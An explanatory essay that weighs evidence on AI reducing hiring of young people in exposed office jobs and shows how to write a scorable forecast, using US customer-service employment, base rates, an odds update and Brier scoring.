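AI has probably led employers to hire fewer young people in some office jobs, given how the gap has widened and where it appears. The effect is far smaller than Amodei's forecast requires. If employment of young Americans in the most exposed jobs kept falling at its average pace since ChatGPT's release, it would not halve until about 2044. That pace could increase, and a sudden change in what AI can do would make past rates a poor guide. But anyone who expects half of those jobs to disappear by 2030 needs to explain why they expect such a change.

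### How to write a forecast that others can score

Here is an example of a forecast that others could score. It concerns customer service, where capability is high and employment may already be falling:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Role | Customer service representatives, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines them |
| Country | United States |
| Headcount measure | Average employment for the year in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households |
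| Outcome and date | At least 25% lower in 2031 than in 2026 |
| Probability | 20% |
| Mechanism | AI settles enough calls and messages alone that human time per contact falls faster than the number of contacts grows |
| Early indicators | Human time per contact, number of contacts, hiring of beginners, call centre jobs abroad |

The probability estimate starts from how often occupations have lost 25 percent of their jobs in five years, which is the same rate as losing 44 percent in ten. In Handel's data, about 15 percent of occupations lost at least a quarter of their jobs per decade and 3 percent lost at least half, so 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, is a reasonable starting point.

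The forecaster then adjusts for what is different about this role. AI can already handle many routine calls, companies can install it without new buildings, and a wrong answer about a late parcel does little harm. Suppose the forecaster thinks this evidence is five times as likely if the role is about to shrink sharply as it is if the role is not. The odds become 5 to 19, a probability of about 21 percent, which rounds to the 20 percent in the example. The factor of five is a judgement, and a factor of two or ten would give a different answer.

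A forecaster can use the headcount identity to check the mechanism before 2031. If the number of contacts grows by 2 percent a year, it will be about 10 percent higher in 2031. For employment to fall by 25 percent, the human time per contact would then have to fall by about 32 percent (0.75 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.68), assuming each representative works the same hours. At a steady pace, it would be down about 14 percent by 2028. The forecaster should lower the probability of the 25 percent fall if time per contact has hardly moved by then, if customers start making many more enquiries because answers are instant, or if companies rehire people after complaints.

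Job titles change, as they did when programmers became software developers, so a fair final score should also count any new title that covers the same work. The scorer should also check whether call centres in the Philippines or India have added about as many jobs as America has lost. If they have, the forecast would be right about the timing but wrong about the cause.

A forecast with a probability also needs a score that rewards honest uncertainty. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a 20 percent chance of jobs disappearing scores 0.04 if they survive and 0.64 if they don't, while a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way. One result can't show whether 20 percent was the right number, but if it was right for a hundred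 different roles, around twenty of them should disappear.
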